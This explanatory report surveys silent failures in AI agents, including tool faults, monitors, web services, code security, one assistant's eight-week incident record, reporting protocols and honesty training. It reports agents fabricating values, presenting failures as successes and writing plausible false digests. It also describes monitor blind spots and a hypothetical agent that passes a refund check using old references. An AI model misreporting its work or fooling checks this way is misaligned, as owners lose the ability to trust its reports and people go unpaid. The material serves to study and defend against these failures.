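Writing out their reasoning also gave agents a chance to notice the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this reasoning, fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. An instruction never to fabricate values reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial data (38% before, 40% after), where an agent that believes it has the whole table has no reason to think the instruction applies.

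In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference between failures with and without an error signal. They made an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, call tools that always returned unusable data. When the tool's status was "error", the model never misled the user under the researchers' main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of responses either asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one.

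Truncated results misled that model only 3.5% of the time, because truncation removed the value it needed. A revenue table cut in half is more dangerous because an agent can still calculate a total from what remains.

Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write a line before each answer, stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Misleading responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool result in this test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The test didn't measure whether requiring the line would also make a model reject good data.

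### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that combined ordinary code with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error had appeared, the second model reviewed each of the agent's steps and could intervene up to five times, for example to stop it repeating a call that would never succeed. The monitor could also put the final answer through four checks:

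1. **Source.** Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value to check, the agent must restate its result, and the code checks it again.
3. **Recalculation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This check runs before the first one can reject anything, since a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
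4. **Relevance.** In the remaining cases, the second model judges whether the agent answered the question that the user asked.

The agent may revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a correct run. Kaynar and colleagues used code for most of the checks because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, had worked badly. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

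With the monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the monitor ran without the relevance check, the share of correct answers was 54.7% and fabrications were 13.4%. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, mostly to review steps, in addition to the agent's 11 steps. The monitor's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the agents, so some of the gain may have come from its advice rather than from the checks.

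The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It engaged only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Even if it had engaged, its checks would probably have passed the 32,000 total, because that number matched the sum of the rows the agent had retrieved and answered the question. To detect the mistake, the monitor would have needed a fact from outside the response, such as how many rows the table contained.

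### Web services that ignore part of a request

Ordinary web services also return wrong data with a normal status. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research services, including databases of genes, chemicals and scientific papers. Eleven of them handled at least one kind of mistake silently:

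- Ten of the 15 ignored a filter with a plausible but wrong name and returned the count for an unfiltered search.
- Three of 14 ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a badly written date.
- Six of 14 returned fewer records than requested, without an error, when the request exceeded their page limit.

The chemistry database ChEMBL, for instance, returned a count of 2,921,148, about 691 times the 4,225 that the correct filter gave. An agent might notice an error of that size. The wildlife database iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error that is much harder to spot.

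In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size, but none for "vice_president". When the researchers wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people.

Whether a service reported an error depended on how its documentation stated the rules. All 111 invalid requests produced an error when the rule was in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rule appeared only in prose. Agents detected 12% of the silent failures they met and repaired none. The researchers, several of whom work for Monid, reached the services through its platform, so the sample includes only services available there.

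*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 scientific tools and found that in most of them, silent failures came mainly from partial results. The service, or the software connecting it to the agent, returned a valid response with some information missing.

### Why warnings changed little

Dip and colleagues asked agents built on seven open-weight models how many of 400 invented catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server returned only a number, so the agents could not inspect the records. They gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs in which one of six silent faults was switched on.

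The researchers then had the harness test each count by sending extra queries. If A and B are two conditions and N is the number of records that meet them, a working service must satisfy:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. An agent queries the service for the tumour samples that passed, but the service ignores the quality filter and returns 120. The harness then queries for the tumour samples that did not pass and for all tumour samples, and gets 120 both times. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 240, so at least one answer must be wrong. A working service would have returned 90, 30 and 120. The harness repeats the test for each condition, which takes at most six extra queries.

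This check supplies the outside fact that the revenue monitor lacked, but telling the agents that a check had failed hardly helped. When the harness attached a warning to the count, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. The agents noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence fell sharply and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. In a related test, a judge model that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. The agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

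One likely reason is that each task asked for a number in a fixed format, and the warning did not offer an alternative. When Dip and colleagues added a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without the check, the same prompt left 73.3% of answers wrong, because the agents had no evidence of a fault. The rate of wrong answers also varied between models, from 0% to 59%.

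An experiment in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) also suggests that a warning needs to give the agent something else to do. When the warnings named tools the agent could use to recover from a fault, task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the list of tools eliminated the gain.

An owner can't rely on an agent to report its doubts. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with deliberately corrupted tool results. The agents adopted 68.0% of the corrupted web-search results. Some agents questioned a result or stated the correct answer in their reasoning, but still gave the user the corrupted version. They rarely mentioned the conflict.

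### Letting the harness withhold the number

Dip and colleagues got the most consistent results by moving the decision from the model to the harness. If a count fails the check twice, the harness removes it from the response and instructs the agent not to guess. The harness rejects any answer containing a count that has not passed the check. After two rejections, it records that the count cannot be determined.

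| Treatment | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

For every 100 faulty runs, withholding removed about 72 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, and it did not produce any correct answers. Withholding is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good (14/72 ≈ 0.19). That condition seems easy to meet for most uses of a count.

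One of the six faults, which made the server ignore the word "not", probably caused many of the lost correct answers. It seldom affected the agent's own count, but it broke the harness's extra queries, so the harness rejected correct counts.

In practice, an owner would see both sound and faulty calls. If a quarter of calls were faulty, agents without a check would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. If the harness withheld counts, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong. The extra queries lengthened the average faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and nearly tripled the amount of text it used.

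More capable models had the same problem. Without a check, three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59 to 89% of faulty runs, and Sol was the worst. The warning cut Sol's wrong answers to 11.3%, but the other two were still wrong more than half the time. When the harness withheld counts, no version was wrong in more than 1.4% of runs.

Agents did much better when the harness could return an error identifying what was wrong with a request. Dip and colleagues gave the seven open-weight models documentation for nine of the real services with one filter name changed. Without a check, 89.8% of answers were wrong. With the harness, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. Nearly all of this gain came from a simple rule that rejected any filter missing from the service's published list. The agent then received an error, often with the list of valid filters, and could correct its request.

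The 1.7% figure applies only to faults that the count check can detect. The researchers later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. A service that gives false but consistent answers will also pass, because the harness can compare them only with other answers from the same service.

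Dip and colleagues also had the harness try to repair failed counts by calculating them another way. On the new faults, this produced 49 wrong counts that the harness marked as verified. An owner would be more likely to trust these than ordinary wrong answers, so leaving the question unanswered was safer.

### Code that passes its tests and is still insecure

Programmers often accept an agent's code once it passes their tests. Like an exit status of 0, a passing test covers only what someone chose to check. Tests usually check whether a program works for ordinary users, not whether an attacker could misuse it.

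Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave seven agent systems 150 tasks that involved writing or repairing security-sensitive code. They put the code from 1,030 usable logs through four levels of checking:

1. The code has no syntax errors.
2. It passes the available functional tests.
3. A scanner finds no serious known security weakness.
4. A scoring program finds little sign that outside input could reach a dangerous operation.

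In 252 cases, the code passed the first two levels but failed at least one of the others. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed that 170 were insecure, including 22 with critical flaws.

In one task, a program built a command from a user's input and passed it to the operating system, so an attacker could add commands of their own. The agent added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed.

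Agents left out a necessary protection in 48% of the confirmed cases and added an incomplete one in 21%. In the other 31%, they introduced a new weakness, such as a password written directly into the code.

The 170 cases do not give a failure rate for coding agents in general. Every system used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, all the code was in Python, and the researchers chose tasks to find many kinds of failure. They also report that reviewing agents rarely caught the flaws. But they studied only code that was still insecure at the end, so the cases leave out any flaw that a reviewer caught and another agent fixed.

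Newer agents also often write code that works but is insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and graded the results with hidden functional and security tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the functional tests in 89.1% of tasks and both sets of tests in 24.7%, so only about 28% of its working solutions were also secure by these tests. The best of the six agents, Claude Fable 5, passed both sets in 25.1% of tasks. Everyday code would probably do better, since each of these tasks came from code with a known vulnerability.

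Careful testing by the agent did not necessarily help. Kimi-K3 wrote a feature for importing files and tested it with its own 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a setting that let them create arbitrary objects inside the program. Two other agents used a safer setting and passed all the tests.

The instructions for these tasks did not mention security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of Sol's code that passed both sets of tests rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The code worked almost as often as before, but nearly half of the working code was still insecure.

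The reminder helped least with code that revealed private data or connected to addresses it should have refused. A programmer can fix many weaknesses by following standard practice, but fixing these two requires rules about who may see which data and where the program may connect. The owner has to set those rules before an agent can write the protection or anyone can test it.

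## Eight weeks of unnoticed failures in one AI assistant system

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wei Wu (2026) studied how long faults last in a system that someone relies on every day, and who eventually notices them. The experiments with faulty tools couldn't show this, because the researchers knew where the fault was from the start. Wu studied one personal assistant, which had run continuously on a single Mac since early March 2026.

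The assistant connects language models from eight providers to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, and exchanges messages with its user through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 jobs run on a schedule. Some add to a collection of more than 1,100 notes, and others have a model read the notes and send the user a digest. Wu owns and operates the system, with Anthropic's model Claude as a programming partner. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 software tests and a daily audit that ran 827 checks.

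Wu included an incident if it reached the live system, continued for a time while every automated indicator looked normal, and ended with a full written analysis. Twenty-two incidents qualified between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Wu left out immediately obvious crashes, so the study can't show what share of all failures were silent.

### Five ways an error escaped notice

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice, not by which program failed, because the same mistakes kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

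| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Mac behaves differently from the computer used for testing | 1 | A text tool stopped at a malformed character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| The code depends on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program read a model's output by line number; when the model left out a line, users got a row of separator marks as a title |
| Software discards an error or its cause | 5 | A digest failed two days running, and the alert said only "502: Bad Gateway", not that a provider's free quota had run out |
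| The system turns an error into plausible content | 4 | A digest described a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

Wu counted the exhausted quota as a silent failure even though an alert arrived, because the alert gave the operator nothing to act on. Wu acknowledged that others might classify two or three of the 22 incidents differently. Wu and Claude assigned the classes without an independent check, so the counts are only a rough guide.

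### An error message that became a news report

The invented crisis came from a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes. A model first extracted the main points from the notes in batches, and a second step combined them. The job went wrong as follows:

1. A malformed character in some text from the web stopped a program partway through writing a request to the model.
2. The software that passes requests to the model providers rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
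3. The job's logging function wrote this message to standard output, the channel from which another part of the job was collecting the model's answers. The job saved the error messages as if they were points from the notes.
4. In the second step, a model looked for themes in this material and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

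The Unix rule of silence guards against this kind of mix-up, and Unix also provides a separate channel, standard error, for log messages. Wu's most important fix was to redirect the log messages to that channel with `>&2`. Wu also made the job clean up malformed characters and added instructions against fabrication to the prompts, but regarded the instructions as a last line of defence.

If the job had sent nothing, the user might have noticed and investigated. Instead, a well-written digest arrived on time, so neither a heartbeat nor an alert for a missing message would have detected the failure. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than gray failure. In both, monitoring doesn't register the problem, but in a fail-plausible failure the user also receives a false account.

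The model worked from the material it received, like the agent that correctly added up half a revenue table. It had no tool call to misreport or unfinished task to hide. Tracing each claim in the digest to a particular note would have been more likely to catch the error than checking whether the job had finished.

In another incident, the system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history. The user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, and the model replied with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings.

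Wu describes this class of failure as specific to systems with language models, but one of the four incidents did not need a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, a simple script assembled leftover headings into something that resembled a review. The script also recorded that a model had written the text. A language model makes the problem worse because it can turn almost any error message into a coherent story, whereas a script produces only what its programmer anticipated.

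### The 67 empty checks

The daily audit ran each check using code from a particular field in a configuration file. For 67 checks, about 8% of the total, the code was in a field with a different name. The audit program found the expected field empty, ran an empty command, got no error and recorded a pass. It did this for months, in a system that was only about three months old when the study ended.

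Another fault in the same audit had a similar effect. The summary counted only checks that returned "fail". A check that crashed returned "error", so the summary left it out and reported that every rule held.

In both cases the audit treated silence from its own checks as success, passing each check unless it reported a violation. A check that examined all 40 jobs and found no fault therefore looked the same as one that examined nothing. If each check had also returned the number of items it examined, the 67 empty ones would have stood out because they had no number to return.

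### Breaking the system on purpose

Wu discovered the empty checks through a practice called sabotage validation. Before relying on a new check, Wu and Claude create the fault it should detect, confirm that the check fails, and remove the fault. One new check kept passing while its fault was in place, which led them to the wrong field name and the other empty checks.

The practice also exposed checks that searched the system's files for a phrase and found it in their own code. Such a check can pass every night for a year, but so can a working check if nothing goes wrong, so it takes a fault to tell them apart.

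The owner of the 40 invoices could do the same by adding a 41st, addressed to a mailbox that doesn't exist. If the owner gets no failure notice, reporting is broken somewhere between the agent and the owner. GitLab could have made one backup fail on purpose and discovered that its failure emails weren't being delivered.

The planted fault has to be realistic. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up study, describes an alert that was supposed to sound when no model was available. The alert searched a log for a certain phrase, but the program that kept the real log had never written that phrase. The test passed only because it inserted a made-up log entry containing the phrase. Disconnecting the models would have exposed the problem.

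### How long the failures lasted

Wu reports that the failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour failure began when the agent saved notes on a finished task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the system reserves for a control file. When that file contains text, the model must answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention, and the system deletes the code before sending the reply. As a result, the user received only empty replies or none at all until someone found the file.

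The paper also describes a nine-hour outage, so 13 hours isn't the minimum. Three alarms failed during it. A quiet-hours filter blocked one, a monitor logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was working.

The 60-day failure occurred because macOS denied the scheduled backup job access to an external disk. It also blocked the tools that Wu and Claude used to investigate, which returned empty results. They recorded these results as normal and ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log. They now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

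Wu elsewhere calls the 60 days an investigation, which suggests that the operator knew about the problem for at least part of that time. The longest unnoticed failure may therefore have lasted less than 60 days.

However, the study could include only failures that someone had found by the time it ended. On 28 September, Wu discovered one that had lasted about five months. Two jobs had been saving notes with options that the note-saving program didn't recognise. Each of the 327 times this happened, the program discarded the content, saved the name of the first option as the entire note, printed "recorded" and returned a success status. The fault must have started around the end of April, so it was present during the eight weeks of the study.

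Wu found that the longest-lasting failures involved permissions, installation and connections between programs, which the tests did not cover. Failures did not last because the code was complicated.

### Who noticed

About 70% of the silent failures were found when a person read the assistant's output and noticed something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. The software tests found almost none, but Wu included only failures that the tests had missed. The study therefore doesn't compare reading with testing for failures in general, though it does show that readers found many failures in a system that passed thousands of tests.

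The 70% is also a rough figure from one system, and Wu describes its operator as unusually attentive. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed. An owner who only skims the digests would probably find fewer failures and find them later.

### What the existing rules could prevent

Partway through the study, Wu and Claude checked whether the audit's existing rules could have caught the first 15 incidents in advance. The rules could not have fully prevented any of them and could have given partial warning of two. The pair judged that the rules they added after each incident would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

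The zero follows largely from how Wu chose the incidents. A failure that an existing rule had stopped would not have continued unnoticed, so it would not be among the 15. The more informative finding is that in 12 cases the rules did not cover that kind of problem at all, so running the same audit more often would not have helped.

The 87% is a forecast by the people who wrote the new rules, although the faults they introduced deliberately give it some support. Fixing a single instance of a mistake did not prevent others. Two days after the pair fixed a script that lacked a required line of code, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu reports that no mistake covered by an automatic scan recurred, but none of the scans had been running for more than a few months.

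Claude helped to build the system, analyse the incidents and draft the paper. Anyone can check the dates and the number of tests in the project's public files, but Wu and Claude's judgements about what caused each failure are harder to verify. Wu warns that an AI partner quickly matches symptoms to plausible fixes. In one case, the pair made five successive fixes for a problem that copying one file would have solved. The same habit could produce plausible but wrong explanations of the incidents.

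### An automatic reader

In the follow-up study, Wu tried to automate some of the reading. A program applies five fixed rules drawn from past incidents. One rule flags error codes in text meant for the user. If the text triggers a rule, a model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation it can't find in the text.

In a small test, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known problems and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. They missed all four examples of new problems, such as an invented conference acceptance. The model might recognise some of these, but it normally runs only after a rule is triggered, so most new kinds of fabrication would never reach it. The program also can't help when a failure leaves no text for the user to read, as happened in 16 of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then.

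The reader raised no alerts in its first 12 days of full operation. Wu had committed in advance not to count a quiet period as success, and so reported the reader's accuracy as undefined. The reader itself also failed silently ten times during development. In one case, it examined only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text and reported that the text had been cut off.

### Detection times in other systems

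Other collections cover more systems. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyses 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a model and a document search. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gathers 36 public incidents, many of which did not involve agents. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) list 28 incidents from four agent systems their group built for climate and earth science.

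| Collection | Incidents | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | 22, all silent | 13 hours to 60 days |
| Paul and Nandy | 150, about half silent | Average of 4.2 days for silent failures and 12 minutes for crashes |
| Bajaj | 36, about half silent | Median of 3 days overall, and 30 days when the evaluation itself had failed |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | 28 | About 14 months and over two years for two long-lived faults |

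Paul and Nandy's collection of incidents is the clearest comparison, because its silent failures took about 500 times as long to detect as crashes. Two researchers classified the incidents independently and agreed closely after discussing their differences. In one case, a company's document search returned mostly irrelevant results for nine days, and a model wrote fluent answers from them until a user complained. Bajaj's incidents come largely from court records, regulators and the press, so they are unusually severe.

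Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that their list is not a representative sample. It includes a system that, for more than two years, swapped latitude and longitude when looking up local species. For a question about an inland garden, it retrieved a deep-sea fish, and the model explained that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". People repeatedly accepted such answers, and no one found the fault until someone inspected the code. Wu's operator found most failures by reading, but reading can miss a failure when the model's explanation makes an absurd result look reasonable.

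All these detection times probably understate how long failures go unnoticed, because they exclude failures that nobody has detected. *FailureAtlas* (2026) likewise argues that issue trackers and incident reports probably under-represent silent failures, because most operators have no way to notice them.

One developer, Helwig (2026), reports a much better record in *Memory as Infrastructure*, which describes a memory system for a coding agent. Every small program in the system writes a record each time it runs, and a health check at the start of each session looks for failures and missing records. In two months the programs ran 78,933 times, and the system recorded all 85 failures. Helwig's claim that none was silent covers only the kinds of failure the system was designed to record. The 67 empty checks would have passed a similar test, since each ran on schedule and left a record of success.

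## Rules for how AI agents should acknowledge and report work

Programs that delegate work to one another already use standard messages to accept a task, turn it down or report how it ended. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) published an early set for software agents, long before those agents contained language models. Two current standards cover AI agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use outside tools. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The delegating agent sees a task number and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan, so it relies heavily on what each state means.

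### What each state asserts

| Situation | FIPA request protocol | A2A | MCP tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request received or accepted | Agree (optional) | Submitted | Working |
| Work under way | No message | Working | Working |
| Request declined | Refuse | Rejected | No state |
| More information needed | Not understood | Input required, or authorisation required | Input required |
| Task finished | Inform-done or inform-result | Completed | Completed |
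| Task failed | Failure | Failed | Failed (some errors only) |
| Task partly finished | No message | No state | No state |

In FIPA's protocol, an agent that agrees to a request must later report that it failed, that it finished, or that it finished and what the result was. It may skip the "agree" message when the job is quick.

An agent uses A2A's "submitted" state to acknowledge that it has received a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol, defines "completed" as finished successfully and "failed" as finished with an error. An agent can reject a task at the start or partway through, if it finds it can't do it. The protocol also has an "unspecified" state for a task in an unknown condition, but Ghumare explains that it exists only because the data format needs a value for zero. Agents aren't meant to use it to report doubt.

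MCP's "completed" is the easiest of these states to misread. According to the specification of Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a task is "completed" whenever the tool returns a result, even one the tool has flagged as an error. "Failed" covers only errors in JSON-RPC, the format in which the two sides exchange requests. In the specification's examples, a task that exceeded a usage limit is "failed" and one that returned "Failed to process request: invalid input" is "completed", although the task's owner would call both failures.

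The designers wanted to separate faults in the protocol from faults in the work, and programs can still read the error flag. But a program that reads only the status will count a failed tool call as a success. The rule is also new. In an earlier version, a flagged error made the task "failed", according to the C# documentation from the Model Context Protocol project. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) lists the change among those in the version of 28 July 2026. A company that tracks its failed tasks could therefore see the number drop after an upgrade even if the work has not improved.

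None of the three standards requires evidence that a finished task succeeded. FIPA's "inform-done" carries no result. A2A lets an agent attach outputs, called artifacts, but the agent can report "completed" without any. A list of A2A tasks also leaves artifacts out unless the client asks for them. An MCP server must include whatever the tool returned, which might be a list of payment references or just the words "Operation completed successfully."

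### Silence and lost connections

FIPA's protocol requires an agent that has agreed to a task to report how the task ended, but it has no rule for an agent that crashes before reporting. The standard explicitly leaves out "abnormal or unexpected" endings.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a request waits by default until the task ends or the agent needs something. The client, the program that delegated the task, can instead ask for an immediate reply, but it must then follow the task itself. It can poll for the task's status, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the agent will send them. The task continues if the connection drops, but a client that reconnects may have missed some messages, so the specification warns against using messages to deliver anything critical.

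Notifications sent to a web address can also fail to arrive. The agent must try to deliver each one at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. If the client's server is down for an hour, it may never receive the notification that a task failed. A client that gets notifications should still poll when the task is due.

Polling can also leave a client unsure what happened to its task. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare warns that A2A's software keeps tasks only in memory unless developers change the setting, so a restart erases them. A client that then asks about its task receives "task not found", the same reply it would get if the task ID were wrong or the agent had finished the task and deleted the record.

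Polling is the default in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server must durably record a task before it returns the task's number, so the number is good evidence that the request arrived. The overview of MCP's *Tasks* advises clients to save the number so that they can resume polling after a crash. Each task also has a lifetime, after which the server may mark it as failed or delete it. This lifetime is much like a timeout, but a server can make it unlimited, and a client that polls too late may find no record. A client that loses the number can't find it by listing tasks, because the 2026 version removed that command. A2A added a command for listing tasks in version 1.0.

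Two further rules matter for work that moves money. A2A agents may detect duplicate requests but don't have to, so a client that gets no reply and resends its request could start the job twice. An MCP server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it may finish the task anyway.

### A reporting sequence in six steps

The failures in earlier sections suggest a stricter sequence, but no standards body has adopted it and nobody has tested it as a whole.

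1. The agent accepts or refuses the task by a set time. An acceptance restates the job, with the number of items, what will count as done and when the agent expects to finish. Dr Lind's summary exposed a misunderstanding in the same way, while there was still time to correct it.
2. The agent sends progress by each agreed deadline, as a count of finished items. "Still working" would be only a heartbeat, which a stuck agent could keep sending.
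3. The agent ends with one of four reports: done, partly done, failed or cannot determine. "Partly done" comes with a list of the unfinished items. Agents also need explicit permission to answer "cannot determine", since many report a doubtful number when nobody has offered them an alternative.
4. The agent attaches evidence that a program can check, such as reference numbers from a payment company.
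5. Something other than the agent reads the resulting state and compares it with the original request. Usually this can be ordinary code in the harness.
6. If any deadline passes without a message, the harness treats the task as failed and finds out how far it got before anyone repeats it.

Existing protocols can carry most of this. An A2A agent could attach its list of references as an artifact, and an MCP server could include one in its result. For a partly finished job, they would have to agree on their own format, because MCP's closest feature for batches is a free-text status message.

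### Forty refunds, of which 37 go through

Suppose a shop tells an agent at 9:00 to refund 40 customers a total of $2,400 by 10:00. The agent issues each refund through a payment company under a unique request number.

| Time | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | Acceptance | 40 refunds, $2,400 in total, by 10:00; each counts as done when the payment company lists it |
| 9:20 | Progress | 16 issued, 24 left |
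| 9:40 | Progress | 31 issued, 1 refused, 8 left |
| 9:52 | Final report | Partly done: 37 issued, 2 refused because the customers' accounts are closed, 1 request without a reply |
| 9:53 | Independent check | The payment company lists 37 refunds, worth $2,230, and none for the other three customers |

The agent got no reply to one request, so it couldn't tell whether that refund had gone through. The check of the payment company's records shows that it had not. The harness can now send the request again under the same number, while someone at the shop contacts the two customers whose accounts are closed.

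With only A2A's states available, the agent would have to report the whole job as "completed" or "failed". If it chose "completed", three customers could go without $170 until they complained. If it chose "failed", a program that retries failed jobs might pay the other 37 customers twice, at a cost of $2,230. The unique numbers prevent double payment only if the retry reuses them.

Suppose the agent falsely reports that all 40 refunds are done. The check still finds only 37, because it doesn't rely on the agent's report. The harness should retrieve every refund made from the agent's account since 9:00 and match customers and amounts against the shop's list. If it only looked up the references the agent supplied, the agent could pass the check by including three genuine references from last week. Retrieving every refund would also expose any made to someone who wasn't on the list.

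The false "completed" would stay in A2A's records. According to *Life of a Task*, a page of the protocol's documentation, a finished task can't restart, so any correction becomes a new task. A dashboard for the shop's staff should therefore show the check's result alongside the agent's status.

If the agent sends nothing after 9:20, the harness acts at 9:40, when the next progress report is due. It might find that the payment company lists 21 refunds and pass the other 19 to a second agent. The first agent may only be slow, so the second agent has to reuse the original request numbers, and the shop should withdraw the first agent's access to the payment account.

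The check can't show that the shop chose the right 40 customers, so someone has to review the list before 9:00. It can also miss refunds that a bank returns days after the payment company has listed them. A second look at the records a week later would catch those.

### Training models to admit shortfalls

The sequence would take less work to run if agents' own reports were more reliable. In December 2025, OpenAI described "confessions", a training method that gives models a separate channel for reporting and rewards what they report there. Because an admission then need not lower the task score, the method could remove the incentive for false claims described earlier.

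Most training on tasks that a program can grade has no such reward. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to honesty without it. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit when it had failed. Then they trained it to combine four numbers to reach a target, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated this training 20 times, changing only the random choices.

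| Result after training | Lowest of 20 runs | Highest of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 34% | 49% |
| Failures admitted | 26% | 90% |
| Failures presented as successes | 9% | 28% |

In the remaining failures, the model ended without commenting on whether its answer was right. If a model solves 40% of its tasks, the owner would receive unadmitted failures on about 44% of all tasks at the lowest rate of admission, compared with 6% at the highest.

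Training had no consistent effect on honesty because the reward did not take it into account. The average admission rate fell from 68% before training to 63% afterward, but half of the runs ended above the starting rate. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects the rounding of very small numbers. Admission rates across six such runs ranged from 19% to 85%.

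These were small models working on a puzzle, not agents with tools, but larger models varied too. False claims of success made up between 2% and 59% of failures across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Admission rates varied widely across eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model given only an instruction to report failures. A developer's published honesty figure therefore describes one trained model, and owners can't assume that the next version, or even a repeat of the same training, will match it.

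Feng and colleagues also tested remedies. They penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed, which made admissions much more consistent. The smaller model solved fewer puzzles, and the seven-billion-parameter model solved slightly more.

A control experiment suggests a simpler remedy, which is to specify in training exactly when a model must report a failure. The researchers trained a model to open some answers with "Thanks for the question", without any rule for when to do so. After further training, it used the phrase anywhere from never to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Requiring a final status is one way to give models such a rule for reporting failures.

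In another experiment, telling the model that its answer was wrong did not make its admissions more consistent. Supplying the opening words of a report had a larger effect. A required field might work the same way, although the agents that wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail" also had a required field.

A model can also learn to stop before it does damage. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, point out that when only success earns a reward, even an attempt that will probably fail has a higher expected reward than a safe alternative. Suppose instead that success earns 1 point, failure earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as leaving a doubtful refund for a person to decide, earns r points. A model with a chance p of success then earns more on average by attempting the task only if p > r. If r is 0.8, it should act only when its chance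 of success is above 80%.

Simply adding such a reward made training brittle. With a modified method, Arora and colleagues trained models that kept most of their ability and fell back selectively when they were likely to fail. This would help at the first step of the sequence, when an agent decides whether to accept a task, and again with each doubtful refund. Such training leaves fewer failures for the independent check to catch, but the check is still needed because a model that judges its chances well can still be wrong about a task it accepts.

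### Who answers for a delegated task

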